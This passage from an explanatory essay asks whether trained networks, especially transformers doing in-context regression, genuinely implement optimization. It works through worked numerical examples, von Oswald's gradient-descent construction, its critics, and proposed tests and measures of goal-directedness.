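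Complex eigenvalues are common in the heavy ball method. A lemma in *Provable Acceleration of Heavy Ball beyond Quadratics* (2022) shows that the eigenvalues are complex when the momentum exceeds (1 − √λ)², where λ is the product of the step size and the curvature. In the example, this threshold is about 0.47. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) reports that when heavy ball trains a neural network with large momentum, the directions of sharpest curvature have complex eigenvalues for a significant fraction of the time. If complex eigenvalues ruled out optimization, this standard way of training these networks would not count as optimization.

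Methods for constrained problems rotate for a different reason. Suppose that two factories must together produce 3 units at the lowest total cost, and that producing z₁ and z₂ units costs ½z₁² + z₂². A primal–dual method adds a price p. Each factory adjusts its output towards the level where one more unit costs p, and the price rises while output is too low:

z₁ ← z₁ + 0.5(p − z₁)

z₂ ← z₂ + 0.5(p − 2z₂)

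p ← p + 0.5(3 − z₁ − z₂)

A higher price raises output, but higher output lowers the price, so the Jacobian is asymmetric, with a complex pair of eigenvalues, 0.67 ± 0.58i. Starting from zero, total output overshoots to almost 5 units before the iteration spirals in to z₁ = 2 and z₂ = 1, the cheapest plan that meets the constraint. The cost starts at 0 and ends at 3 because the initial plan, producing nothing, violates the constraint. This is a two-player game like the one behind the spiralling map, but here the balance point solves a minimization problem that someone posed beforehand.

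Tests for symmetry and real eigenvalues show whether an update follows the gradient of a function of its whole state. A trained network that fails them could still be running an optimization method that uses momentum or dual variables, where part of the state holds the candidate answer and the rest is used to update that answer.

### Attention layers that fit a regression

In one well-studied case, researchers named the objective first and then compared a trained network with it. The case concerns in-context learning, in which a transformer performs a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Here the examples are pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), and the network must predict y for a new input x_q. A standard way to do this is to fit a linear rule y = w·x by gradient descent on

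L(w) = (1/2N) Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)².

Von Oswald and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, showed how attention can take these steps without storing w anywhere. Let each example's token hold xᵢ and the remaining error eᵢ = yᵢ − w·xᵢ, and let the query's token hold x_q and the current prediction. A gradient step of size η changes the prediction by

(η/N) Σᵢ eᵢ(xᵢ·x_q)

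and changes the error at example j by the same sum with xⱼ in place of x_q and the opposite sign. These are sums over tokens, weighted by how well each token's input matches another's. Linear attention, which omits the usual exponential weighting, computes exactly such sums.

Take the examples (1, 1) and (2, 3), the new input 3 and η = 0.2.

| Updates | Errors at the examples | Implied w | Prediction | L |
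|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 3) | 0 | 0 | 2.50 |
| 1 | (0.30, 1.60) | 0.70 | 2.10 | 0.66 |
| 2 | (−0.05, 0.90) | 1.05 | 3.15 | 0.20 |
| 3 | (−0.23, 0.55) | 1.23 | 3.68 | 0.09 |
| Limit | (−0.40, 0.20) | 1.40 | 4.20 | 0.05 |

Every update is a gradient step on L, but a Jacobian symmetry test on the tokens would not detect this. The errors affect the prediction but not vice versa, so the Jacobian of the whole state is asymmetric. The gradient is with respect to w, which the network represents only indirectly.

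Von Oswald and colleagues then trained a single linear attention layer on random regression problems. It reached the same loss as one gradient step with the best step size, and its predictions were almost identical. After rescaling the weights, they could average the trained and constructed versions without raising the loss. The match also held for inputs on a different scale from the training inputs. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent and matched a variant that also transforms the inputs to correct for curvature. When they repeatedly applied a layer trained for one step, with damping, it behaved much like repeated gradient descent.

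Theory explains part of this result. *Transformers Learn to Implement Preconditioned Gradient Descent for In-Context Learning* (Ahn et al., 2023) proved that for one layer of linear attention, the global minimum of the training objective implements a single step of preconditioned gradient descent. Le and colleagues describe a similar result for looped models, whose best weights perform several such steps. They also describe a normalized linear-attention model that learns power iteration. These proofs cover only restricted models and data distributions, and they do not extend directly to practical transformers.

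The regression layer fits Flint's definition poorly. If someone raises the second error from 1.6 to 2.1 after the first update, the prediction settles at 4.8 instead of returning to 4.2, because the layer has overwritten the labels and has no other record of them. Injecting the original labels at every update and storing w would fix this.

Readers disagree about whether the layer meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition. In comments on the forum post *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, davidad saw "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice". Another commenter, nostalgebraist, replied that the layer computes one fixed formula, which coincides with the gradient of the squared error, rather than taking an arbitrary loss and descending it. In nostalgebraist's view, calling the layer an optimizer is vacuous unless it can adapt to a change of objective.

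The objection is correct that the squared error is built into the weights, but the objective also depends on the examples. New examples give a new L with a new minimum, and the same layer finds it. The program z ← (z + 7)/2, by contrast, converges to 7 from any starting value.

### From small models to language models

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, distinguish the claim that some transformer weights make in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent from the claim that ordinary language-model training produces such weights. The constructions prove the first claim. The networks in those experiments were trained only on regression problems, so they provide little evidence about the second.

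Shen and colleagues also point out that the constructed matrices are almost entirely zeros, unlike those of the language model LLaMa-7B. This objection is weak, because rotating the coordinates would fill in the zeros without changing the computation. Their better argument is that gradient descent averages over all the examples, so the order of the examples cannot matter, whereas language models are sensitive to it. This rules out gradient descent on all examples at once, but not methods that process them one at a time. According to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a causal mask turns the construction into a method of this second kind, but its step size does not shrink, so it is not guaranteed to reach the best fit.

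Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced how three language models with 3 to 4 billion parameters learn from up to twelve examples to label sentences with invented words such as "foo" and "bar". About twenty attention heads write the class of each example sentence into the token of the label that follows it. At the new sentence, about ninety later heads find the label tokens whose stored class matches and copy their labels. Swapping the two labels throughout a prompt reverses the model's preference. In one model, transplanting only the attention values at the label tokens in nine layers reproduced 86% of that change. Gao and Gao conclude that the models perform a lookup in which no step resembles a gradient update.

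One gradient step from w = 0 is itself a lookup, so the contrast is less sharp than it sounds. In the regression example, the first prediction is 0.1 × (3 × 1 + 6 × 3) = 2.1, a sum of the labels 1 and 3 weighted by how well each example's input matches the new one. The two accounts differ from the second step on, when gradient descent replaces the labels with the remaining errors. Evidence that a language model optimizes in context would therefore have to include something like those errors at the example tokens, shrinking from layer to layer. Gao and Gao found a different organization, at least for tasks with two classes and short sentences.

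Other results suggest that the mechanism depends on the task and the training data. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained transformers on sequences from a set of Markov chains. Depending on the number of chains, the networks memorized them or learned to generalize, and they used two qualitatively different mechanisms. For another kind of sequence, *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) links trained networks to one step of mirror descent, a relative of gradient descent for probabilities. Its experiments use a simplified transformer without feedforward layers to make it easier to verify which estimator the network has learned.

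### What would support the stronger claim

The forum post *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space* asks which model GPT supposedly trains internally, what loss it uses, and how it infers that loss from a prompt. Similar questions apply to any looped network.

First, an objective should be simpler than a list of the network's fixed points. The squared error L(w) meets this requirement because the same short formula applies to every set of examples. The objective ¼(z − 7)² for the program z ← (z + 7)/2 does not, because it is no shorter than saying that the program ends at 7.

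The proposed objective should also predict what happens in conditions that weren't used to choose it. A return to the same fixed point after a small push is weak evidence, because this happens at every attracting fixed point. New inputs are more informative, as in von Oswald and colleagues' test with a different scale, and so are disturbances for which the objective and a rival account predict different results. For example, the regression account predicts that raising one stored error from 1.6 to 2.1 moves the final answer to exactly 4.8. The rival account that the network recalls a memorized answer would not predict that number.

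The most demanding test is to replace the objective and check whether the iteration minimizes the new one. In the factory example, when the required output changes from 3 to 6, the same rule converges to the plan (4, 2). Plug-and-play image restoration passes a version of this test whenever someone reuses a denoiser for a new task, because only the data term changes. In the regression layer, an experimenter could replace each error with its sign at the point where attention reads it. The updates would then be gradient steps on the average absolute error, which in the example is minimized at w = 1.5. With small steps, the prediction should therefore settle near 4.5 instead of 4.2. If it did, the stored errors would have the causal role described in the account.

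For a looped sudoku network, a researcher would need to find where the state records conflicts within a box, and then suppress that record. If the network searches by counting violated rules, it should start to accept grids that break only the box rule. It might fail instead if it reaches solutions in some other way. A negative result would be hard to interpret, since the researcher may have edited the wrong part.

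### Is a useful description enough?

Some philosophers would reject the demand for evidence about mechanisms. Daniel Dennett holds that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. On this view, if describing a network as a minimizer helps engineers predict its behaviour, there is no further fact about whether it "really" optimizes.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) quantifies Dennett's idea. Its score measures how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given utility function, with some degree of competence, than by guessing at random. In the paper's example, cheese lies to the left or right of a mouse, and the mouse goes towards it 80% of the time. This mouse scores 0.19, compared with 0.69 for one that always finds the cheese and 0 for one that moves at random. A system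 also scores zero for any goal that it cannot affect.

The score depends on which utility functions we allow. If we allow all of them, every deterministic system gets the maximum, because some function rewards exactly the choices it makes. The score is informative only if we restrict the class of functions in advance. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) summarizes a method by Laurent Orseau and colleagues that estimates the probability that a system is better described as an agent with a goal than as a device. For the spiralling map, "multiply by A and add x" is a complete description, and no objective improves on it. So if we justify an objective by its usefulness, we again need it to be simple and to predict something new.

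Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and deny that goal-directedness can be measured objectively. In their view, a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. They ask, for example, whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese or just to stop being hungry, when the same behaviour can fit all three.

This problem can be stated precisely for networks. After three updates, the regression layer reaches w = 1.225. To three decimal places, that is the minimum of a different objective, L(w) + 0.179w², which penalizes large weights. The output alone is consistent with the layer having partly minimized L(w) or completely minimized the penalized objective. The choice between these descriptions is up to the observer only until someone finds an experiment that distinguishes them. A fourth update is such an experiment, because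 it moves w to 1.31, while a network that had finished minimizing the penalized objective would leave w at 1.225.
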